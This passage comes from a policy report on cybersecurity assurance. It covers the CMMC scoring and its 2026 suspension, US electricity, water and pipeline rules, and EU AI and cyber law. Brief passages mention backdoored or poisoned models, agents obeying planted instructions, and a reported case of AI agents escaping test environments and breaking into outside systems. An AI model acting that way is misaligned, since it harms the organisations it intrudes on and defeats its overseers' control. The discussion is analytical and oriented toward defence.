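### Why 105 points can be a fail

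A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap matters. A contractor that misses two five-point requirements, three three-point ones and four one-point ones scores 110 − 10 − 9 − 4 = 87.

A contractor that scores at least 88 of 110 points, the 80% minimum set by the programme's rule, can get a conditional pass and has 180 days to close its remaining gaps. Section 170.21 of the rule limits which gaps can remain open during that time. Each must be worth one point, except for encryption that works but lacks federal validation, which is worth three. A few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must be met before the contractor can get the conditional pass.

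A contractor loses five points if no users have multi-factor authentication, and three points if only remote users and administrators have it. The contractor may not defer fixing either gap.

| What the contractor lacks | Score | Result at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication for everyone | 105 | Fail |
| Multi-factor authentication for ordinary users on site | 107 | Fail |
| 22 one-point requirements that may wait | 88 | Conditional pass for 180 days |
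| 23 one-point requirements that may wait | 87 | Fail |

The rule is sensible because one stolen password could let an attacker into the first contractor's network and undo much of its other security work. It also means that a buyer who looks only at the scores can be misled into preferring 105 to 88.

The same scoring applies when a contractor assesses itself. The contractor also checks its own repairs at the end of the 180 days, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC* page. ("Department of War" is the defence department's second official name, now used in most of its announcements.) Detailed scoring helps an honest contractor decide what to fix first, but it doesn't stop a dishonest one from reporting the maximum score of 110.

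### Too few assessors

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment. GAO reports that 14 more firms had passed the government's examination and were waiting for authorisation, and another 14 were waiting to be examined.

When the department issued its rule in 2024, it estimated that 76,598 contractors would need an outside assessment. By July 2026 officials put the number at more than 100,000, according to *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. If each contractor needs one assessment every three years, the December workforce would have had to handle the following workload.

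| Contractors that need an outside assessment | Assessments a year | Per assessment firm | Per lead assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,598 | 25,533 | 278 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | 362 | 115 |

Even on the lower estimate, every firm would have to finish more than one assessment each working day. Secureframe reports that the number of firms had grown to 103 by the end of March 2026, but that they had issued only 1,074 Level 2 certificates. That total understates their capacity, because few contracts yet required a certificate and many contractors had no reason to hurry. Demand would also have built up over several years as contracts came up for renewal. Still, assessors would have needed to work many times faster than they had.

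GAO warned in March that the department had not worked out what to do if assessors ran short. Officials said they could waive the requirement where necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if the department used them often, would undermine the purpose of the assessments. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, and four months later it suspended the requirement.

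Approving assessors faster would have risked approving unqualified ones. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorising assessment firms and lacked a quality check to confirm that each firm had met every condition. A certificate from an assessor who is not competent to find weaknesses adds little to a contractor's self-assessment.

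### What a certificate costs

The department estimates that an assessment costs from $4,042, for the simplest self-assessment, to $117,768, for an outside assessment of a larger company. According to CSIS, the department's estimate for an outside assessment of a small company is about $102,000, of which only about $31,000 goes to the assessment firm. The rest pays for preparing documents and for the company's own staff time.

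The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that speaks for small companies, estimated a much higher cost of about $593,800. The department assumed that contractors already met the 110 requirements, as their contracts had obliged them to since 2017, and counted only the cost of proving it. The SBA included much more of the cost of becoming secure, such as new equipment, software and staff.

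The SBA also estimated the cost with self-assessment, at about $388,600. So even on its figures, replacing the auditor with a self-assessment saves a company roughly $205,000, or a third of the total. The company still has to pay the other two thirds, unless it skips the security work because nobody will check. A company that had skipped this work for years would see the audit as extremely expensive, since it would be paying for the overdue work as well.

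The burden also falls on small firms that have been honest. A company bidding for its first defence contract must pay for its network and its assessment before it earns anything, while an established competitor may already have both. CSIS also notes that large contractors often demand Level 2 from suppliers that do not handle CUI, in case they do later. Those suppliers gain very little security for the expense.

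CSIS suggests ten-year loans, which a company could repay through its contract prices. A Senate bill would offer grants of up to $100,000 each for Level 2 assessments, up to $50 million in total. If every grant were for the full amount, the money would cover grants to 500 companies, less than 1% of those that need an assessment.

### The July suspension

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second and all later phases of CMMC, effective immediately. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), said the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. In a memorandum, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification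 Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026).

Besides postponing the November date, the department told contracting officers to remove outside and government CMMC assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Programme offices that had already begun asking for audits therefore had to stop. The 110 requirements, the self-assessments and the duty to report breaches stayed in force, and the department said it would carry out "select government-led assessments" in the meantime.

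The shortage of assessors is the best argument for the suspension. If the department had kept to its timetable, it would probably have had to either delay contracts or grant waivers in bulk. But the shortage was a reason to prioritise the contractors that most needed an audit, and the department suspended audits for all contractors, including those on its most critical programmes.

Davies made two further arguments in September, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. One was that an assessment captures only a single moment, while security has to keep pace with the threat. This is true, and AI models that can break into networks make it more pressing. But a self-assessment every three years also captures only a single moment, and nobody outside the company checks it. Continuous monitoring might be better than either, and the department could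 have kept the audits while developing it.

She also argued that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a factory floor, which an attacker could stop without stealing any drawings. CMMC's rules require contractors to document this equipment, but assessors do not check it against all 110 requirements. She is right about the gap, and it supports adding requirements for factories, but someone would then need to check that contractors meet them.

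Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who led the early work on CMMC, argued the opposite in August. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), she wrote that this was not the moment to loosen the standard. Like the assessment firms, she has a stake in the programme, which she helped to build. Most of the evidence for her view is evidence against self-assessment, from the inspector general's reviews and cases such as LOGZONE. There is little evidence yet that certified contractors suffer fewer breaches, because so few had certificates when the department stopped requiring them.

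A smaller programme might have met both sides' main objections. If each of the 103 assessment firms could complete 50 assessments a year, which is only a guess, they could cover about 15,500 contractors in three years, a fifth of the department's 2024 estimate. The department could reserve those assessments for the contractors whose secrets would do the most damage if leaked. Alternatively, it could let every contractor self-assess and audit 5,150 of them at random each year, giving each about a 7% yearly chance of an audit. If audits always caught false scores, the penalty would need to be about 15 times what a contractor saved each year by cheating to deter it from doing so.

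### What the review heard

The department set up a task force with 60 days to review the programme, and asked contractors for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said over half supported the pause and some reform. This is weak evidence of what contractors in general think, because people chose whether to reply, five of the seven questions were about cost and administrative burden, and the department promised in the request's title to reduce both. Assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules.

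According to *CMMC Pause*, a post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, Federal News Network reported on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect, and some also named the cost of outside assessments. Most of these costs come from the requirements themselves, so suspending the audits does little to reduce them.

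The Small Business Administration's advocacy office called uncertainty about controlled unclassified information (CUI) the "most frequently cited concern" of small businesses. Government offices mark documents inconsistently, and a large contractor that is unsure may treat everything as CUI and pass the strictest requirement down to every supplier. Better marking would take the department some effort, but it could reduce the number of companies that need an audit without weakening the check on the rest. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, wanted the department to run the programme better rather than postpone or weaken the requirements.

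Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps by late October. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work under other security frameworks, different deadlines for closing gaps, and a move to NIST's newer version of the requirements. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form. At the end of October, no change had been approved and there was no new date, so contractors continue to assess themselves.

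### Large contractors as checkers

Some suppliers still face pressure to be audited despite the suspension, because the biggest defence companies can set their own conditions for suppliers. In April 2026 L3Harris's missile business told suppliers that handle CUI to send proof of certification by 30 July where its government contract required it, and warned that those without it would be excluded from the programme. The department's July order does not force companies to drop conditions they set for their own reasons. Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their buyer before cancelling an assessment. Certification also remains available to any contractor that wants it, as The Cyber AB has stressed, though as the accreditation body it has an interest in the scheme continuing.

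Lockheed Martin asks its suppliers for less. Since July, a supplier that reports a Level 2 assessment skips the company's detailed risk questionnaire and gets a "green" rating, whether an outside firm or the supplier itself did the assessment. As in the used-car problem, few suppliers will keep paying for the more expensive outside audit if buyers reward self-assessment equally.

Civilian agencies may also rely on self-assessment. A proposed rule would require almost every federal contractor that handles CUI to meet NIST's requirements, but contractors would attest to their own compliance, with no outside or government assessment.

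### When a false score becomes fraud

With the audits suspended, the main deterrent to a false score is the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. This gives employees who know the real score a reason to report it, which ordinary self-assessment does not.

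Defence contractors and researchers have settled several such cases.

- MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025. Its own head of security had brought the case, as described in Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. His share was about $851,000.
- Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025). Two former members of the university's security team had brought the case. The government alleged that the university had submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist.
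- LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026, as announced in the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* release. It did not admit liability.
- Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026 over one business unit's alleged failings, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* note.

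Unlike the first two cases, LOGZONE's began with a government audit rather than a whistleblower, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. Without the assessors' visit, the company's perfect score might still be in the database. Enforcement and audits therefore work better together, and with fewer audits, prosecutors will probably hear of fewer false scores.

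The payments are also modest. A small company that avoided the $388,600 the SBA estimates for security with self-assessment, and expected to pay what LOGZONE paid if caught, would save money on average unless its chance of being caught was above 77%. Legal fees, lost contracts and the embarrassment of a public settlement raise the cost of being caught, and larger cases have led to larger payments. But a company that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught may still take the risk.

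The law also covers only contractors who knew their statements were false or should have looked harder. A company that honestly misunderstands a requirement owes nothing under the Act, even though its drawings are just as exposed. An auditor would catch both honest and culpable errors. Lawyers expect the suspension to increase the risk of such lawsuits, since contractors will now rely entirely on their own statements. Lawsuits also come late. LOGZONE's score stood for more than two years before the assessors came, and the settlement followed about two years after that. The settlement could not have recovered any files that a foreign intelligence service might have copied in the meantime.

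### Building AI security on a suspended scheme

In December 2025, while the department was still phasing in CMMC, Congress decided to use it as a base for AI security. Two sections of the fiscal 2026 defence act deal with this.

Section 1512 concerns the department's own use of AI. It gave the department 180 days to write a policy for securing its AI systems throughout their life against threats such as tampering with a model, planting instructions in its inputs, and copying it through repeated queries.

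Section 1513 directs the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, and to write them into its contract rules. The requirements would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. The act's definition of AI includes model weights, source code and the data and methods used in training. The framework must address poisoned data, tampering, theft and disloyal employees, and should extend existing schemes such as CMMC as far as possible. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

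The policy and a status report to Congress on the framework were both due by 16 June 2026. There is no public confirmation that the department met either deadline. Congress set no date for the contractor requirements to take effect and asked only for a plan with a timetable. CMMC is a discouraging precedent, because almost six years passed between the act that called for it and the first contracts that required it. At the same pace, AI suppliers would face their first binding requirements in late 2031.

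The suspension of CMMC, four weeks after the June deadline, leaves section 1513 in place. The department can still write AI requirements and add them to the 110 that remain in force. For now, it lacks the part of CMMC that would have sent someone to check that companies meet them. If the department follows the current model, a company that trains a targeting system would attest that nobody had poisoned its data or copied its weights, and the company might be wrong about both without knowing.

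Even a fully working CMMC would have been an awkward base for AI assurance, because its requirements mainly keep information from leaking. They would help protect model weights, since a network that guards missile drawings well should also guard a weights file. They are much less useful for detecting a backdoor already in a model, or an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a captured document. A contractor could truthfully report a score of 110 and still deliver a sabotaged model. An assessor trained to check passwords and access logs would not normally be able to detect the sabotage, and the department would need to find people who could from a pool even smaller than the 633 assessors it had for CMMC.

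The Defense Department can start testing before the general framework is ready. The July order removed CMMC assessments from contracts but left room for other inspections, so an office buying a targeting model could still require the supplier to hand over the weights and training records and let government testers attack the model before delivery. These requirements would protect one purchase at a time, and only where the office has the expertise to set them.

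## Binding rules for electricity, water, pipelines and the European market

The US defence department can set security terms only for companies that want its contracts, but a law can bind a whole industry. American electricity companies have had mandatory cybersecurity standards, backed by audits and fines, since 2008, while water utilities have mostly received advice. The government gave pipeline companies advice until 2021, when it began issuing orders after a criminal cyberattack led one company to shut down its pipeline.

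### How the electricity rules work

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which made reliability standards for the high-voltage grid compulsory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first eight cybersecurity standards, known as NERC CIP, in January 2008.

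FERC cannot write a standard. NERC assembles a drafting team, mostly from the industry, and companies then vote on the text, which needs a weighted two-thirds majority. FERC can approve the result, send it back, or order NERC to address a problem the standard leaves out. Electricity companies therefore help write the rules that bind them, much as suppliers do at ETSI, but a regulator can reject a weak draft.

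The standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes. Each company sorts these systems into high, medium and low impact, and low-impact systems face far fewer requirements. A control centre that runs 1,500 megawatts of generation within one interconnected grid is rated at least medium impact.

Six regional bodies carry out most of the audits. They audit the organisations that operate and balance the transmission grid at least every three years, and decide which others to audit according to risk. Electricity users pay for this work through charges, so a utility doesn't pick its auditor or negotiate the fee, whereas plants in Gujarat once did both. Auditors ask for records, interview staff, inspect equipment and check samples, but they do not normally try to break in.

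A violation can cost a company more than $1.5 million a day. In 2019 NERC imposed the largest known penalty under these standards, $10 million for 127 violations. It withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy.

### Companies that report themselves

In the first half of 2025, NERC and the regional bodies received 863 reports of possible violations. According to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025), the companies' own controls had found nearly 80% of them. These figures cover all reliability standards, but cybersecurity accounts for a large share. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports more than 800 violations of five Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in 2025, compared with 89 violations of the most-reported operating standard.

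Companies have good reasons to report their own violations. Regulators usually close minor cases without a fine, and fewer than 10% of the cases they processed in that half-year posed a moderate or serious risk. A company that conceals a violation risks a larger penalty when it is audited. Most defence contractors now expect no such audit, so they have less reason to report violations.

The number of reports is a poor measure of security, however. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from the western regional body, says CIP self-reports have risen 50% in four years. The rise may reflect worse security, but WECC says stronger internal controls and new versions of the standards also affect the number.

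Incident reports are just as hard to interpret. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). Attackers may have had little success that year, or companies may have missed intrusions, as one of the two organisations in CISA's exercise did.

### What FERC's auditors found in 2025

FERC has also audited a few companies itself each year since fiscal 2016. Its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that most practices FERC staff examined met the standards, but describes three recurring problems.

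Some companies had put control centres in the wrong category because they left small generators out of their calculations. One company operated over 500 small sites with a combined capacity of more than 1,700 megavolt-amperes, comparable to a large power station. An attacker who took over the control centre could have reached all of them, yet a low-impact rating would have exempted the company from most of the requirements.

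Other electricity companies had hired contractors for compliance work without checking that it was done. One contractor never finished reviewing a company's firewall rules, which left unnecessary connections open in both directions. Another company's vendor missed a test, required every two years, of a system that controls doors. The standards hold the electricity company responsible even when a contractor does the work.

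The third problem was that two companies used cloud services to control access to buildings or computers and could not show that they complied with the standards. FERC's staff acknowledged that the standards "simply do not contemplate" cloud services. A utility cannot easily run background checks on a cloud company's employees, record the exact configuration of its servers or scan them for weaknesses, all of which the standards may require. Some vendors had nevertheless advertised their services as CIP-compliant.

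FERC published these findings without naming the companies. This protects utilities whose flaws an attacker could exploit, but it also means a utility cannot find out whether a neighbouring company it is connected to has such flaws.

### Most grid equipment faces lighter rules

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) concludes that most of the technology that operates the grid now falls outside the medium- and high-impact rules. Large power stations are closing while smaller solar, wind and battery sites multiply, and outside companies often control or maintain these sites remotely. An attacker who took over many of them at once could cause serious damage, even though each site matters little to the grid on its own.

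The rules also leave out the data that substations and power stations exchange with control centres, although they protect data sent between control centres. Utilities often send this unprotected traffic over lines leased from telecommunications companies, using old protocols with no encryption. NERC cites Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecommunications networks, as a reason not to trust those lines. Section 215 does not cover local distribution networks, which bring power to homes.

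In Order No. 918, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, a stronger standard for low-impact systems. Companies will have to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC estimates that this will cost about 400 small companies $33,938 each. Two members of the public objected that the standard sets no deadline for responding to a detected attack. FERC replied that companies must already have incident response plans and that NERC was working on guidance.

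Multi-factor authentication is still only a suggestion for these systems, but NERC wants to make it compulsory. Buchanan's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) reports that the team working on the change first met in May 2026. It may take years to produce a rule. For comparison, an expert group recommended the CIP-003-11 controls in October 2022, and ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) gives July 2029 as their effective date.

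### Water: a check that lasted seven months

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and many have only a few staff. A 2018 law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to write an emergency plan. Every five years they certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but they do not send in the assessment or the plan.

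In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. States already did these inspections every few years to look for problems such as leaking tanks and faulty pumps. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new obligation without following the procedure for making rules, and that state inspectors lacked the expertise. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

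Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies said the group had probably exploited poor password security and a direct connection to the internet. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water. The EPA's checklist for inspectors had included default passwords, but with inspections only about every three years, an inspector might well not have reached Aliquippa before the attack.

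The EPA still enforces the 2018 law. In May 2024 it reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated the law's basic requirements, for example by leaving sections out of their assessments or plans. Some still used default passwords, and some had a single login shared by all staff. The agency did not choose the systems at random, so the national rate could be quite different.

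The EPA's inspector general scanned the internet-facing systems of 1,062 large water suppliers and reported in November 2024 that 97 of them, serving about 27 million people, had critical or high-risk weaknesses. Such a scan misses everything behind the firewall, but it is cheap, covers a whole sector and does not rely on the utility's own account. Bills in Congress would go further and create a counterpart to NERC for water, with standards that the industry would write and the EPA would approve.

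### Pipelines: from fixed steps to outcomes

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport screening. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews. It had asked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, to take part in a cybersecurity review, but the company postponed it.

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its business network. The attackers had logged in with the password of an old remote-access account that had no multi-factor authentication. Colonial shut the pipeline down as a precaution and restarted it five days later. Filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran dry, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

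Within three weeks the TSA ordered the operators of the most critical pipelines to report cyber incidents and compare their defences with its guidelines. In July it added specific measures with deadlines. Operators complained that these measures suited office computers better than pipelines, where a hurried patch can stop a pump and some controllers cannot accept a complex password. Many had to ask the TSA to approve alternatives.

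The TSA rewrote the order in July 2022 to specify outcomes. For example, an operator must separate its networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if an attacker takes over the office computers. Such separation might have spared Colonial the shutdown. The operator chooses the method and describes it in a plan, which it must follow once the TSA approves it. Since 2023 operators have also had to assess at least 30% of their measures each year and all of them within three years.

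Two inspectors could still disagree about whether a network is separate enough, but the approved plan gives them something specific to check. But TSA staff have to understand every plan they approve, which is feasible for about a hundred operators and would be much harder for thousands. The permanent rule the TSA proposed in November 2024 would cover only about 115 of some 2,100 pipeline systems.

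### Why the three sectors are not an experiment

| | Electricity | Water | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main binding duty** | Detailed standards since 2008 | Risk assessments and emergency plans under a 2018 law | TSA orders since 2021 |
| **Usual check** | Regional auditors | The utility's own certification | The operator's assessments under a TSA-approved plan, plus TSA inspections |
| **Public findings** | Most violations are minor and self-reported | Over 70% of inspected systems broke basic requirements | Few |

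Mandatory audits may have made electricity companies more secure than water utilities, but the two sectors differed long before they had different rules. Large electricity companies can employ security teams and often recover the cost through regulated prices. A town with 4,000 residents may have one person running its water plant, and a legal requirement would not give that person more time to meet it.

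The figures also measure different things. An electricity company can violate hundreds of detailed requirements, so more rules produce more violations, while the EPA's 70% figure mostly reflects missing paperwork. Attackers also choose their targets, and a criminal seeking a ransom may prefer a pipeline to a village water system. A better test would introduce the same audits in randomly chosen water systems first, then compare their intrusion-test results with those of systems not yet audited. Researchers in Gujarat made a similar comparison using pollution readings.

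### Twelve years for virtual machines

Virtualisation lets one physical computer act as several separate ones. Companies had used it widely for years when NERC began Project 2016-02 in 2016. The CIP standards were written for physical devices with fixed configurations inside a fixed perimeter, so a utility that moved software between virtual machines could struggle to show that it complied.

NERC sent the revised standards to FERC in July 2024. FERC (2026) approved them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 July 2028, about twelve years after the project began. The project also had other tasks, and companies can adopt the new standards as early as late November 2026. Utilities need time to change equipment that they cannot easily switch off. But FERC says virtualisation has significant security benefits, so the slow process also delayed better security.

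FERC used its review to close a loophole in NERC's proposal. A company whose equipment cannot meet a requirement currently has to apply for an exception. NERC proposed letting companies decide for themselves when equipment was incapable, with no duty to report it, arguing that applications were a burden and that auditors could check the decisions later. FERC accepted that companies need not ask permission, but it ordered NERC to set clear criteria, collect a report of every exception and report the totals to FERC each year. Without this, neither regulator would have known how many exceptions companies were making.

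NERC has not finished its rules for cloud services, and its drafting team was still collecting informal comments in August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the proposal as a parallel set of "100-series" standards, more flexible than the existing ones. If this project took as long as the one on virtualisation, its rules would arrive in about 2035. By comparison, AI models progressed from AISI's small, weakly defended network to Zero Energy in only eight months of 2026.

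### An AI tool under the existing rules

The CIP standards have no requirements specific to AI, but they apply to AI software much as they do to other software. A utility with a control-room tool first applies the 15-minute test. The standards would cover a model that can send switching requests, but probably not one that forecasts next week's demand. A tool that only advises the operator is harder to classify, because the harm depends on how quickly the operator acts on bad advice.

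If the tool is part of a medium- or high-impact system, several familiar duties apply:

- The utility must approve, train and run background checks on the people with access to it.
- Before installing an update, it must verify the source and integrity of the software where the supplier provides a way to do so.
- It must record the tool's configuration and assess its vulnerabilities at least every 15 months.
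- It must consider the supplier's security when buying the tool.
- It must protect sensitive information about its systems, which limits what staff can paste into an outside company's chatbot.

None of this would reveal a backdoor, and the standards do not require anyone to test whether an AI agent follows instructions planted in a maintenance note.

A utility that relies on a hosted model inside a medium-impact control centre would face the problems with cloud services that FERC's auditors described, so the standards favour a model that runs on the utility's own servers.

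The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC's 2026 audits raised concerns about AI tools' access under the personnel standard, CIP-004-7. In *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, the consultancy asks which updates should require a utility to approve a tool again. For example, an update might let a tool that could previously only read logs change settings, although nobody has reviewed it for that purpose.

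The electricity industry did not consider AI a leading risk when NERC surveyed it in July 2025. Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th in the results that Buchanan presented, just ahead of stolen grid information and slow regulation. NERC's example was a poisoned data set that makes an automated system repeatedly adjust transformers until the grid becomes unstable. Only 88 people or organisations responded, and about half said the list of risks was too long. The survey also came well before the 2026 advances in automated attacks.

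The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 covers some of what the standards leave out. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI, since an established method may do the job with less risk. They associate predictive models with the layers close to physical equipment, and language models mainly with the business systems above them. They also advise operators to test a tool away from live equipment before using it, decide in advance what performance is unacceptable, and include AI failures in their incident plans. Finally, they recommend asking suppliers to disclose any AI built into a product and to let operators switch it off.

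An operator can ignore all of this without breaking a rule. NERC could turn parts of it into a standard, but its roadmap does not recommend any AI-specific standard.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. These requirements match the threats facing the control-room tool much more closely than the CIP standards do.

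The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating, or in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The supplier is the first to judge whether a system meets this definition. A tool that warns of dangerous overloads probably would, but one that only trims energy costs, and whose failure endangers nobody, would not.

The supplier also judges whether the system complies. For infrastructure systems, the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the supplier reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No outside body has to test the system. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only certain biometric systems may need an outside assessment. AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts, follows the existing procedure for those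 products, which may involve an outside body.

National authorities can investigate later by demanding the documents and training data and, if those are not enough, the source code. Breaches can cost a supplier €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a high-risk system seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must report the disruption within two days of learning about it.

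These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to meet them were late, so the EU amended the Act to allow more time. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army that buys a targeting system therefore gets no assurance from the Act and has to write its own requirements into the contract. If the supplier sells the same system to a civilian operator, the civilian version has to comply.

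### Brussels and the most powerful models

The European Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models adequately against theft and intrusion. Here too the developer does the first check, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

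The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach, according to an October report in The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a model during testing, when its developer knows least about it.

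The investigations would also affect whether companies report such incidents. Electricity companies report small violations partly because regulators treat those violations leniently. An AI developer that expects a heavy fine if it discloses an incident may search its records less thoroughly, unless it expects a heavier fine for staying silent.

### Operators and products in Europe

The NIS2 directive covers organisations that run essential services, including electricity, water, oil and gas. Europe therefore has one framework for these sectors, while the United States has three. The directive generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets, which excludes many small water suppliers.

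Under NIS2, operators must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable for failures. The maximum fine for "essential" organisations is at least €10 million or 2% of turnover. Authorities can inspect these organisations at any time, but they normally examine the less critical "important" ones only after evidence of a problem. The directive sets no minimum frequency for inspections. The operator usually pays for any outside audit that an authority orders.

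Protection also varies by country, because each member state writes the directive into its own law. The deadline for doing this was October 2024, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 states that they had not fully written it into law.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products rather than the organisations that use them. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must ensure that their products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, list each product's components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. Products made exclusively for defence or national security are exempt.

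Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, about 90% by the Commission's estimate. Some more sensitive products, such as password managers, need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer fully applies a recognised standard, and firewalls need one even if the manufacturer does. Manufacturers of open-source products in either group can assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation. A high-risk AI product that meets the Act's security requirements generally also counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

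The Cyber Resilience Act has lighter rules for open-source software. A volunteer who publishes code without making money from it has no duties under the Act. "Open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support projects used in commercial products, must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in the projects they help to develop. They do not need a CE mark, and authorities cannot fine them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could give maintainers a lot of help, although they would still have to review each fix.

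| European rule | Who checks first | Who can check later |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: safety systems in infrastructure | The supplier | National authorities |
| AI Act: the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | The Commission |
| NIS2: essential organisations | The operator | National authorities, at any time |
| NIS2: important organisations | The operator | National authorities, after evidence of a problem |
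| Cyber Resilience Act: most products | The manufacturer | National authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act: firewalls | An outside body, with an exception for open source | National authorities |

European law therefore sets binding requirements but mostly leaves the first check to the company. A utility that buys an AI tool with a CE mark cannot tell from the mark whether anyone other than the supplier has tried to attack it. A false declaration is riskier for the supplier than a broken voluntary pledge, but only if an authority has the staff to examine it. Those authorities will need the same AI security specialists that auditors, defence ministries and suppliers are trying to hire.

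## State control of models, suppliers and components

A government that lacks the specialists to examine every AI system can instead decide who may build, sell or use one. The United States has barred AI made in certain countries from defence use, designated an American developer as a supply-chain risk, held back new models and paid approved factories to make military chips. Officials can take any of these steps without first finding a flaw in a product.

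### Why the builder matters

The case for such control rests on the limits of testing. Scanners miss some planted backdoors, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for certain models no test can find them all. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He described tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. His altered compiler added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it copied the alteration into that version too. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code, and anyone who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong.

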